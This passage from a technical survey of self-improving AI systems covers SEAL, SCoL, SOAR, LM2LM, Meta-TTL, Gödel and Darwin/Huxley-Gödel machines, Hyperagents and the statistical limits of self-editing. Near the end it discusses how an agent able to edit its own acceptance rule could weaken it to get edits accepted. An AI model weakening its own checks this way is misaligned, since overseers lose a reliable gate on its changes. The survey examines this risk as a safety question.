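This trains the model to write better self-edits, but does not directly train it to learn better from a given self-edit.

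Zweiger and colleagues first tried PPO and GRPO. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Training was unstable with both methods, so they switched to ReST-EM, a simpler method that finetunes the model only on successful self-edits. This follows the approximate gradient above because the reward is 0 or 1, and self-edits with a reward of 0 add nothing to that gradient.

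The simpler method may be less effective. In a controlled comparison on a synthetic counting task, *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) found that GRPO outperformed this kind of filtering by 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points. Repeating the filtering for three rounds recovered only 3.2 points of the largest gap. The reward in that task came from a quick check of an answer, so the result may not apply to SEAL, where each reward depends on a noisy training run.

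### Learning facts from a passage

The first experiment used SQuAD, a collection of short passages with questions about them. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, read a passage and listed its implications. A copy of the model then trained on the passage and the list, and answered roughly five questions without seeing the passage again.

The outer loop ran for two rounds. Each round used 50 passages with five self-edits per passage, and the program trained and tested the model three times for each self-edit to average out random variation. The final test covered 200 other passages and 974 questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model trained on one passage at a time and when it trained on all 200 together.

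| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and self-edits, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and self-edits, after reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, so restating the content matters. Reinforcement learning then added 7.3 points in the single-passage test. The resulting lead over GPT-4.1, a much larger model, is 0.7 points, or about seven questions. GPT-4.1 worked from the same plain prompt and received no training for the task, so the comparison does not show how good its data could have been.

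An appendix to the SEAL paper puts the gain in perspective. Zweiger and colleagues repeated the single-passage experiment with four other prompts.

| What the prompt asked for | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of implications | 39.7 | 43.7 | 47.0 |
| A long list of implications | 49.3 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| A very long list of implications | 45.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 |
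| Several rewritten versions of the passage | 49.4 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| Questions and answers | 37.3 | 42.8 | 48.7 |

Adding the word "long" to the original prompt raised accuracy by 9.6 points, a larger gain than two rounds of reinforcement learning produced. Part of what the model learned may have been to write more, as it did in an example that Zweiger and colleagues print. But reinforcement learning also raised accuracy with the three prompts that started out better, by 2.5 to 7.1 points after two rounds. The best result came from choosing a good format by hand and then training the model.

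### Choosing training settings for puzzles

The second experiment gave the model control over the training settings. It used ARC, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of grids illustrate a hidden rule and the solver must apply it to a new grid. A self-edit specified which of four kinds of data augmentation to use, such as rotating or resizing the example grids. It also specified the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and whether to train on all of the text or only on the answers.

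The model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, is small and had no special training on ARC. Zweiger and colleagues used only puzzles that the model could solve after finetuning with very good settings, 11 for training and 8 for testing. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote 15 self-edits per puzzle. During testing, it wrote five per puzzle, 40 in all, and the score was the share that led to a correct answer.

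| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Showing the model the examples without finetuning | 0% |
| Self-edits before reinforcement learning | 20% |
| Self-edits after reinforcement learning | 72.5% |
| Best settings designed by people | 100% |

The rise from 8 successful self-edits to 29 is large enough to show that the model learned to choose workable settings from a menu. It is weak evidence about performance on ARC as a whole, because the selection removed the puzzles that finetuning could not solve. The selection also largely explains the 100% in the last row. The 40 self-edits come from only eight puzzles, so each puzzle accounts for 12.5 percentage points.

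The experiment also doesn't show that the model fitted its strategy to each puzzle. The human settings were the same for all eight puzzles, so a model that always wrote those settings would have scored 100%. Zweiger and colleagues make a related point when they defend the small training set as large enough for learning a fixed self-edit.

### Forgetting after many self-edits

In both experiments the model started afresh for each test. A model that keeps its updates faces *catastrophic forgetting*, where training on new material damages what it learned before. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits for eight passages in a row, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined. They had not rewarded the model for remembering, and they suggested adding a penalty for doing worse on earlier tasks.

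Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, tried such a penalty over 100 passages. Their system, SCoL, lets the model choose where to store new information. A Transformer, the usual design of a language model, processes text through a stack of layers, and SCoL's model names up to ten of its 28 layers for an update. In training, the program tries ten such choices for each passage and keeps the best. A choice earns the accuracy on the new passage minus the average loss on earlier ones:

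$$r = A_{\text{new}} - \frac{\lambda}{t-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\left(b_s - A_s\right)$$

$A_{\text{new}}$ is the model's accuracy on passage $t$, $b_s$ is its accuracy on passage $s$ just after learning it, $A_s$ is its current accuracy on $s$, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to forgetting. All the methods in the table trained the model on the same implications, which a SEAL-trained model had written in advance.

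| Method | New passage, just after training | Earlier passages, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL, one update after another | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Always updating the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |
| SCoL without the forgetting penalty | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| SCoL with the penalty | 35.4% | 20.5% |

SEAL's updates ruined the model over this longer sequence. The penalty in SCoL preserved more, but so did the simple rule of updating the last ten layers. The learned choice did better than that rule on the newest passage. Even with the penalty, the model finished by answering fewer questions about the earlier passages correctly than it had before training on any of them.

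Stale rewards also affect SCoL, and more strongly, because every update it keeps changes the model that makes the next choice. Wang and colleagues address this by running a whole sequence of 50 passages, recording which choices did better than others, and using those comparisons to improve the starting model. With filtering like ReST-EM's, the model soon repeated a few lists of layers. Learning from pairs of better and worse choices kept more variety at first, but between the second and fourth rounds, the number of different lists the model wrote for 100 passages fell from more than 80 to 33 under one version of the reward and to 5 under the other.

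### Letting the model design the self-edit

SEAL's model fills in a format that people chose, and the table of prompts shows how much the format matters. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let the model propose the format too. Each format, called a *template*, consists of an instruction for creating training data and the settings for finetuning on it. In each round, the model wrote five templates and filled in each one three times for each of 50 passages. The program then finetuned the model on the best templates and the best data they had produced.

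In one version, the model had no memory beyond its weights. In the other, it was also shown an archive of the two best and two worst templates so far, which initially held human-written templates from SEAL. The table gives accuracy on 200 validation passages, where round 0 is the model before any reinforcement.

| Round | Human template, implications | Human template, rewriting | Own templates, no archive | Own templates, archive |
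|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 50.3% | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 26.3% | 46.9% | 27.9% | 39.5% |
| 2 | 23.9% | 45.6% | 27.9% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 27.9% | 43.6% | 28.1% | 37.7% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 36.5% |

Without the archive, letting the model write its own instructions brought no clear benefit over the weaker human template. The model settled on instructions to turn the passage into metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes, which poorly preserve the facts that the questions ask about. With the archive it did much better, but its templates came to resemble a blend of the two best human templates it had seen, so some of the credit goes to the people who wrote those. Neither version beat the rewriting template as it stood before training.

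The archive did help the model recover from a mistake. In round 0, the model proposed learning rates so high that they wrecked the finetuned copies. Two of those templates entered the archive as the worst examples, and the model then avoided similar settings. After that the archive stopped changing, since no new template was good or bad enough to enter it. The five templates in each round became almost identical, as their text similarity rose from 0.81 to 0.98. Cheong and colleagues suggest that such a system needs an explicit reward for novelty.

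Some caution is warranted with these scores because each one for the model's own templates comes from a single template that the model wrote for all 200 passages. The absolute scores are also not comparable with SEAL's, because Cheong and colleagues used a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and left the original passage out of the training data so that only the model's own text could help. In this setting, reinforcement lowered the rewriting template's score by 9.6 points, whereas in SEAL it raised the score by 6.2 points. The benefit of the outer loop evidently depends on training details that neither experiment isolates.

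### Separating the teacher from the learner

In SEAL, one model both writes the self-edit and is trained on it. Zweiger and colleagues note that a separate teacher model could write the edits for a student model. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) built such a system, SOAR, from two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They collected mathematics problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning gets almost no signal from these problems because it needs some correct answers to reinforce.

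Without access to the hard problems, the teacher writes sets of 64 practice problems with answers, and a student trains on each set for ten steps. The teacher's reward is the student's gain in accuracy on a sample of the hard problems, averaged over several students because single training runs are noisy. The student then returns to its earlier weights. When the average reward over three rounds exceeds one percentage point, the best student becomes the new starting point, and later rewards measure improvement over it.

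This arrangement limits staleness because updating the teacher does not change the student, so a practice set keeps its value until the next promotion. SOAR also trains its teacher with a policy-gradient method related to GRPO, so such methods can work in an outer loop like this.

A model trained directly on hard problems from one benchmark solved 9.6% of the hard problems kept for testing, given 32 attempts at each. Adding the teacher's problems raised this by 9.3 points, while giving direct training four times as many samples raised it by only 2.8. Only about a third of the useful practice problems had a fully correct answer, so a filter for correctness would have discarded most of them, even though the student's measured improvement showed that they helped.

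### What each evaluation costs

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses a reward that takes little computation, such as a comparison with the correct answer. In SEAL, every reward requires finetuning and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round on SQuAD took 750 of these runs and about six hours on two H100 processors. SEAL also needs test questions for every passage, although Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write them itself.

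The time and compute needed to evaluate proposals limit how much an outer loop can learn. A larger reinforcement learning run might evaluate 25,600 proposals, which would take 9 to 13 days at SEAL's speed. The figure of 25,600 comes from *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses it for a harder case, where a model proposes changes to how other language models train from scratch. At 45 GPU-hours per experiment, testing every proposal in that case would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost over $16 million.

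The LM2LM system replaces most experiments with predictions. A frozen model, GPT-6 Sol, uses records of 100 real experiments to estimate how much each new proposal would help. These estimates are the rewards for training the proposer, a version of Qwen3.8. Three times during training, the system runs the proposals with the highest predicted gains and adds the real results to the records, for a total of 200 real experiments.

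The predictions become outdated for a different reason than SEAL's rewards do. A proposal's true value stays the same, but the proposer increasingly makes kinds of proposal that the old records do not cover. When Lin and colleagues kept the 100 records fixed, the predictor's accuracy at ranking pairs of proposals fell from 72% to 37%, below the 50% expected from guessing. In one case it kept overrating a harmful change to the optimiser, and related proposals grew from 30% to 79% of the proposer's output for that family of models. With fresh results, accuracy was still 61% at the end.

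In real tests on new tasks with standard language models, LM2LM's proposals reduced prediction error by an average of 0.017 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.0065 for GPT-6 Sol's own proposals. Before training, the proposer's ideas made the models worse on average. After training, 39% of its ideas still did, so a predicted improvement needs to be confirmed in a real run before anyone adopts the change. Training on 200 fixed records, half of them chosen at random, gave an average reduction of 0.015, so most of the benefit did not depend on updating the records.

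### Learning how to rewrite an agent's instructions

An agent can also improve between attempts without changing its weights if something rewrites its *system prompt*, the standing instructions it receives before each task. *META-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the rewriting process. An *actor* model attempts a task several times. After each attempt, a second model reads the record so far and writes a new system prompt for the actor. Training changes only the *meta-prompt*, which tells the second model how to learn from the record.

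Lou and colleagues score a series of $K$ attempts by giving later ones more weight:

$$\text{W-AUC} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} k\,J_k}{J_{\max}\sum_{k=1}^{K} k}$$

$J_k$ is the score on attempt $k$, and $J_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. An agent that scores 20, 40 and 60 out of 100 gets 0.47, and one with the same scores in reverse order gets 0.33. But an agent that scores 50 every time gets 0.50, so a good start also raises the measure.

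*Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) trains a model to edit prompts and rewards each edit by how much it improves the score. In its example, one edit lowers accuracy from 80% to 70% and another raises it from 30% to 60%. Rewarding the final accuracy would give the harmful edit the higher reward (0.7 against 0.6), while rewarding the change gives −0.1 and 0.3. The paper also notes that a model trained only on the original prompt is badly prepared for later rounds, when it must improve prompts it has already edited.

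Meta-TTL's outer loop proposes a revised meta-prompt based on one series of attempts, then compares it with the current one on validation tasks. It divides the score difference on each task by the spread of that task's past scores, so that tasks with widely varying scores do not dominate, and averages the results. The new meta-prompt replaces the old one if the average is positive. The models' weights stay fixed, so earlier scores remain comparable, unlike SEAL's.

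The main experiments used Gemini 3 Flash as the actor and GPT-5 to rewrite its prompt. The table gives W-AUC on text adventure games, websites and customer-service tasks. The third column gives results for the same two models with an untrained meta-prompt, as a baseline for measuring the effect of the training.

| Test | Prompt never changes | Untrained meta-prompt | Best other method | Meta-TTL |
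|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three games used in training | 0.195 | 0.215 | 0.323 | 0.396 |
| Three new games | 0.228 | 0.286 | 0.325 | 0.414 |
| Two new websites | 0.694 | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.766 |
| Customer service in a new industry | 0.272 | 0.433 | 0.525 | 0.583 |

Results on the new tasks are better evidence than results on the familiar games, where a meta-prompt could contain solutions. The gains on the new tasks are uneven. On the game Zork 3, Meta-TTL scored 0.427 and the best other method scored 0.423.

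Lou and colleagues also compared their outer loop with GRPO, using a much smaller model to rewrite the prompts. On new games, their method scored 0.232 after 350 practice runs, while GRPO scored 0.174 after 1,920. The untrained model scored 0.168. Training a meta-prompt cost $30 to $70 per benchmark and required no finetuning.

Because the result is text, people can read what the system learned. One rule is to build on the best behaviour so far and test uncertain ideas where failure would lose few points. Another is that when an actor repeats a forbidden action, the rewriting model should treat this as a failure to follow instructions, instead of giving the same advice again. The next prompt should then word good advice more clearly and replace advice only if it was bad.

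## Agents that rewrite the code that improves them

Meta-TTL replaces its meta-prompt whenever a new one has a higher average score on validation tasks. An agent that edits its own program also needs a rule for accepting edits, and its mistakes can do more harm, because a bad edit may damage the code that makes later edits. Designers have based such rules on mathematical proofs, test scores, and the scores of an agent's descendants.

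### Accepting a rewrite only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, set the strictest standard. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. It takes its name from the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formulas that refer to themselves. Utility is typically the expected reward over the rest of the machine's single life:

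$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\;s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's complete internal state (including its program), $Env$ is the state of the environment, $t$ is the current time and $T$ is the end of the machine's life.

The initial program has two parts. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The other, the *proof searcher*, looks for useful rewrites. It starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, what the designer knows about the environment, the initial program itself and the utility function. The search runs as follows:

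1. The searcher tries out small programs called proof techniques, which write proofs line by line. Each line must be an axiom, follow from earlier lines by a rule of logic, or record something the machine has read from its own memory.
2. A proof technique can also write a candidate program to take over from the current one.
3. The searcher checks whether the last line of the proof is the *target theorem* for that candidate.
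4. If it is, and there is still time to act on it, the machine hands control to the candidate, which may rewrite everything, including the proof searcher.

The target theorem compares two futures from a time $t_1$:

$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=1),\,Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=0),\,Env(t_1)\big]$$

The switchbit is 1 if the machine runs the candidate and 0 if it carries on as before, and ⊕ means "the same state with this bit set". Carrying on as before includes searching for other rewrites, so the right-hand side already counts any better rewrite the machine would find later. In the six-round game, the machine could prove that preparing now leads to 25 points and that waiting leads to at most 22. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem is the general result that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite that passes has higher utility than waiting for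 an alternative.

Like Levin search, the searcher gives each proof technique time in proportion to its probability. If a technique $w$ would find the proof in a certain number of steps, the searcher needs at most about $1/P(w)$ times as many. This factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem, but it can be enormous. If techniques consist of instructions from a set of 50, a technique of 20 instructions has a probability of about $10^{-34}$. The machine can speed up its own searcher, but only after the slow version has found a proof that the change is worthwhile.

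Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must pass over some rewrites that would help. Schmidhuber is not troubled by this, because people could not prove those rewrites useful either. He gives doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher as an easy case. The speedup is clearly worth the moment it takes to make the change, and the machine can prove this without calculating the exact utility of making the change or not making it.

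Most changes to a modern agent are harder to judge. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool to a programming agent built on a language model. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the model was trained, and a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. No one has axioms from which to derive the answer. Axioms can also be mistaken, so a machine with a wrong description of its environment could validly prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

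### Testing rewrites instead

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. Each agent consists of a language model, whose weights never change, and the Python code around it, which holds the prompts, the tools and the order of work. The first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. The system keeps an *archive* of agents and repeats this cycle:

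1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads a log of the parent's failures and describes one general improvement, in the form of a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child takes a programming test. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

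The score therefore does not decide whether an agent survives, only how often it becomes a parent. For an agent with test score $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ working children, the weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents with few children. Suppose that the archive holds three agents:

| Agent | Score | Children | Weight | Chance of selection |
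|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

B is the most likely parent because nobody has yet tried to build on it. C can still be chosen, in case its design turns out to be a good starting point.

Testing every child thoroughly would cost too much, so the system tests in stages. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, each child first attempts 10 tasks. If it shows that it can edit code, it attempts 50 more. Only agents that solve over 40% of these 60 tasks and rank in the top two of the archive continue to a total of 200 tasks.

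Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. They also tested three restricted versions.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
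| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

These scores come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, which later models have far surpassed, so the comparisons between versions are now more informative than the scores themselves.

The archive mattered most. Without it, one bad edit handicapped all later ones, and the agent hardly improved. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have discarded them. Letting improved agents do the editing added 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. But a version in which the first agent made every change still achieved 19 of the full system's 30-point gain on SWE-bench, so most of the gain there did not depend on agents becoming better at improving themselves. A SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 with the full system, compared with $10,000 with either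 a fixed editor or no archive.

The Polyglot column overstates the gain because its final score is that of the best of many agents on the same 50 tasks used to choose among them. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points compared with 24 on the 50-task subset. Three runs on the subset averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the system's lead there over its restricted versions is unlikely to be the result of one lucky run.

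Many of the changes were ordinary good engineering. The agents learned to view part of a file, to replace a single passage, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose among them. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 59.5% with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, little of the benefit carried over to other models. The gain was 1.3 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some edits evidently compensated for weaknesses of a particular model.

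The agents could not edit the language model, the tests, the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the step that turns failures into requests. The design assumes that an agent that programs better will be better at improving itself, since self-improvement is a programming task.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption and found it weak. A high-scoring agent may produce poor children, and a mediocre one may start a line that keeps improving. Their alternative, first released in 2025, judges an agent by its *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants.

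The value they want to know is the agent's *clade metaproductivity*, the expected performance of the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

$$\text{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right]$$

$C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ at the end of the search, and $U$ is the share of tasks an agent solves. Since the future clade is unknown, the system uses the success rate of the clade so far:

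$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tests taken by } a \text{ and its descendants}}$$

Here is an invented comparison of two agents with two children each:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Own tests | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| First child | 10 of 40 | 27 of 50 |
| Second child | 8 of 40 | 33 of 60 |
| Whole clade | 48 of 130 (37%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |

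The Darwin Gödel Machine would choose A over B 73% of the time because A's own score is higher. The Huxley-Gödel Machine favours B because B's children improved on it. For an agent without children, the only evidence is still its own score.

The system chooses a parent by drawing a random success rate for each agent and taking the agent with the highest draw. Each rate comes from the range that is plausible given the test record of the agent's clade. Bandit researchers call this *Thompson sampling*. A clade with few tests has a wide range, so its agents sometimes get the highest draw and the clade gets another chance. The draws vary less as the budget runs out, which concentrates the search on the best clades.

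The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates testing from editing. It assigns one task at a time, usually to agents that have done well, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine gives each new child a batch of tests, even if the child fails the first nine. Testing successful agents more often weights the clade's average towards its best members, which brings it closer to the maximum in the definition. The Huxley-Gödel Machine makes a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, which allows about 55 agents after 800 tests.

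Wang and colleagues compared the estimates by calculating how well each correlated with the best score among an agent's descendants. They excluded the agent itself and, for the clade estimate, the branch containing the best descendant, so that the estimate would not include the score it was being compared with. The third method in the table, SICA, always edits the best agent so far.

| Estimate | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
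|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score, SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Clade success rate | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The weighted figures count agents with more tests more heavily. The clade estimate was higher in every comparison, but its lead on SWE-bench is smaller when every agent counts equally (0.512 against 0.444).

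A better estimate should lead to better agents. In the next comparison, all methods started from the same agent, and each could run up to 800 tests on sets of about 60 tasks.

| Method | SWE-bench | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | stopped by errors | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
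| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is about two tasks on each set, which could easily be chance. The time saving is much larger, but some of it comes from starting a new job whenever a processor is free rather than from the better choice of parents.

In a longer run of 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the score with GPT-5 mini rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related set that the search had not used, the final agent solved 40.1%, up from 34.8% for the initial agent. This roughly matched a leading human-designed agent, which solved 39.6% with the same model, or one task fewer. The gain on the new tasks was about two thirds of the gain on the original ones.

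Wang and colleagues prove that an agent that knew the true clade metaproductivity could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's performance counts, that tests are repeatable, that proofs take no time and that every edit uses the same amount of resources. These assumptions remove the hardest parts of the original problem, which are the restriction to a single life and the time spent searching for proofs. The theorem also requires the true clade metaproductivity, which the system only estimates. The Decoder described the system as a step towards a true Gödel machine, but not yet one.

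Judging an agent by its descendants shares a weakness with the success-story algorithm. A lucky or brilliant edit late in a lineage raises the rating of every ancestor, including those that did not contribute to it.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

Both of these systems work on programming tasks, where an agent that improves at the task may also improve at editing itself, whereas learning to write better poetry doesn't make an agent better at editing its own code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues address this by combining a *task agent*, which does the task, and a *meta agent*, which edits both the task agent and itself, in one editable program. The first meta agent receives little more than the location of the code, the past results, the number of iterations left and an instruction to change anything.

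The gains in paper review and robot reward design over a fixed meta agent also depended on the archive. Without it, the median test score for paper review stayed at 0.0, and the robotics score was less than a third of the full system's. On Polyglot, where the older design's assumption holds, the new system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, and its score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%.

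Giving the meta agent an unfamiliar task is a stronger test of whether it has learned to improve other agents. Zhang and colleagues took agents from the reviewing and robotics runs and had them grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent, let it produce 50 new task agents, and measured how much the best one improved on the first. The table gives medians over five runs.

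| What came from the earlier runs | Gain in test score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent. This is the clearest evidence among these systems that an agent improved its own method of improvement. Meta agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine produced no gain, even in the version people adapted to the earlier tasks. As with paper reviewing, part of the 0.620 comes from learning to answer in the right format.

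The improved meta agents had written their own record-keeping tools. One program stored every agent's score and subtracted the average of the previous five results from the average of the latest five, a measure of learning progress. Another kept written conclusions. According to one note, an agent with 63% accuracy rejected too many papers, a second with 61% was better balanced, and the next step should be to combine them. A later note recorded that an edit had gone too far, so the agent now accepted 94% of papers.

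Earlier learning made the search faster at first, but this advantage did not clearly last. After 200 iterations on mathematics grading, the whole system reached 0.640 when it started from the transferred agents and 0.610 when it started from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. One limitation is that the tasks and the language models stayed fixed.

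### Updating the procedure on a slower clock

A hyperagent may change its improvement procedure at any iteration, perhaps in response to one unlucky result. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) updates the procedure less often, so that several results can inform each change. Its agents improve by editing *skills*, which are text files of instructions. Each line of descent has a task skill for doing the work and a meta-skill for improving the task skill. The meta-skill's five parts govern how to diagnose a failure, which past cases to consult, how many new versions to try, what edit to propose and how to apply it.

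The fast loop takes the worst result from a batch of training examples, proposes edits to the task skill and tests them on validation examples. Every $H$ iterations, the slow loop revises the meta-skill. It summarises the recent edits and their results in the form of a single failed example, so the same five-part procedure can work on itself. The measure of a meta-skill $m$ is the average improvement of the $K$ new skills it produces from a skill $s$:

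$$P(m \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(U(s'_k)-U(s)\big)\right]$$

If a skill scores 50% and its three children score 56%, 50% and 53%, the estimate is 3 percentage points. The system chooses parents by a weighted sum of their own score, this estimate and a bonus for skills it has rarely chosen. The estimate covers only one generation, so an edit gets no credit for gains in its grandchildren. Children that fail to improve on their parents cannot become parents, although they can serve as examples for later edits. This rule would have blocked the line of agents that led to the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent.

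All parts used the same frozen model, Gemma-4 31B. The table gives gains in accuracy on test tasks, in percentage points.

| Test | Over the model without a skill | Over evolving the task skill alone |
|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 23.54 | 6.38 |
| SealQA | 16.09 | 8.05 |
| ALFWorld | 1.92 | 1.92 |

On the two question-answering tests, editing the task skill produces at least half of the total gain, and the evolving meta-skill adds the amount in the last column. On ALFWorld, the model already scored close to the maximum.

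### How much evidence an edit needs

MetaSkill-Evolve accepts a new skill as a possible parent after any improvement on its validation batch. An agent that makes enough edits will find some that raise the score by chance. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when an agent that selects edits using limited data can still learn rules that work on new data.

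Their answer is that learning remains possible for every distribution of data if and only if the agent's *reachable family* has a finite *VC dimension*. At any moment, the agent can express a certain family of rules for turning inputs into answers, and an edit may enlarge or replace that family. The reachable family is the union of all the families that the agent's way of choosing edits could lead to. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set of examples that its rules can label in every possible way.

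Their example is an agent that sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree $d$ can give any labels to $d+1$ points, so one of degree nine can fit ten examples perfectly even if their labels are random. Raising the degree never makes the fit worse, so an agent that rewards itself for fit has no reason to stop raising it. Each edit looks harmless, but without a cap on the degree, the family of classifiers the agent can reach has infinite VC dimension.

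If the reachable family has a finite VC dimension $K$, then with enough examples every rule in it has a measured error close to its true error. The gap between the two shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{K/m}$, where $m$ is the number of examples, so a rule that does well on the data also does well on new cases.

If there is no finite limit, then for any sample size $m$ there are $2m$ points that the family can label in every way. Suppose coin flips determine the labels and the agent sees $m$ examples drawn from these points. Some rule in the family labels all $2m$ points correctly, but the agent has no information about the labels of the points it has not seen, which are at least half of them. It will get half of those wrong on average, so its average error rate is at least a quarter. This holds for every $m$, so no amount of data is enough for every distribution.

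Limiting the VC dimension of each version of the agent separately isn't enough. A family with only one rule has a VC dimension of zero, but if an agent can move among unlimited single-rule families, the VC dimension of its reachable family may be unbounded. Changes that affect only how the agent searches a fixed family, such as a new learning rate, don't change the VC dimension.

Wang and colleagues turn the condition into an acceptance rule with two gates:

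1. The error on separate validation data must fall by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$.
2. The new family must lie within a larger family that the designer fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most $K$.

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest likely gap between measured and true error, and $\tau$ is the smallest true improvement worth accepting. The margin includes $2\varepsilon$ because the old error may be measured too high and the new one too low. With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least $\tau$, so the agent can't accept edits forever. If the error starts at 0.40, the best possible error is 0.10 and $\tau$ is 0.02, the agent can accept at most 15 edits. It can reuse the same validation data for all its edits if nobody chose the limits by looking at those data.

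The rule is too strict for the benchmarks in this section. For $n$ validation tasks, $\varepsilon$ is roughly $\sqrt{K/n}$, ignoring constants and the confidence term. Even with $K=5$, 60 tasks give an $\varepsilon$ of 0.29, so an edit would have to lower the error by more than 58 percentage points. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 would take 2,000 tasks. An agent that can write any Python program also has no obvious small value of $K$.

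The edits in these systems may still be useful. The theorem covers the worst possible distribution of data, while the coding agents kept much of their gain on unfamiliar tasks. The theorem also assumes that examples are independent and come from a fixed distribution, and it covers only one kind of edit at a time. Without a cap, though, a higher validation score cannot guarantee improvement, so a designer needs held-out tasks to measure how much of the gain is real.

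The guarantee also depends on the gates staying in place. If an agent can edit its acceptance rule, weakening the rule may be the easiest way to get more edits accepted. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every change to them to preserve the limit on the reachable family. The last option also requires checking whatever verifies those changes, and they do not claim to have solved that regress.

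## Dividing credit among learning strategies

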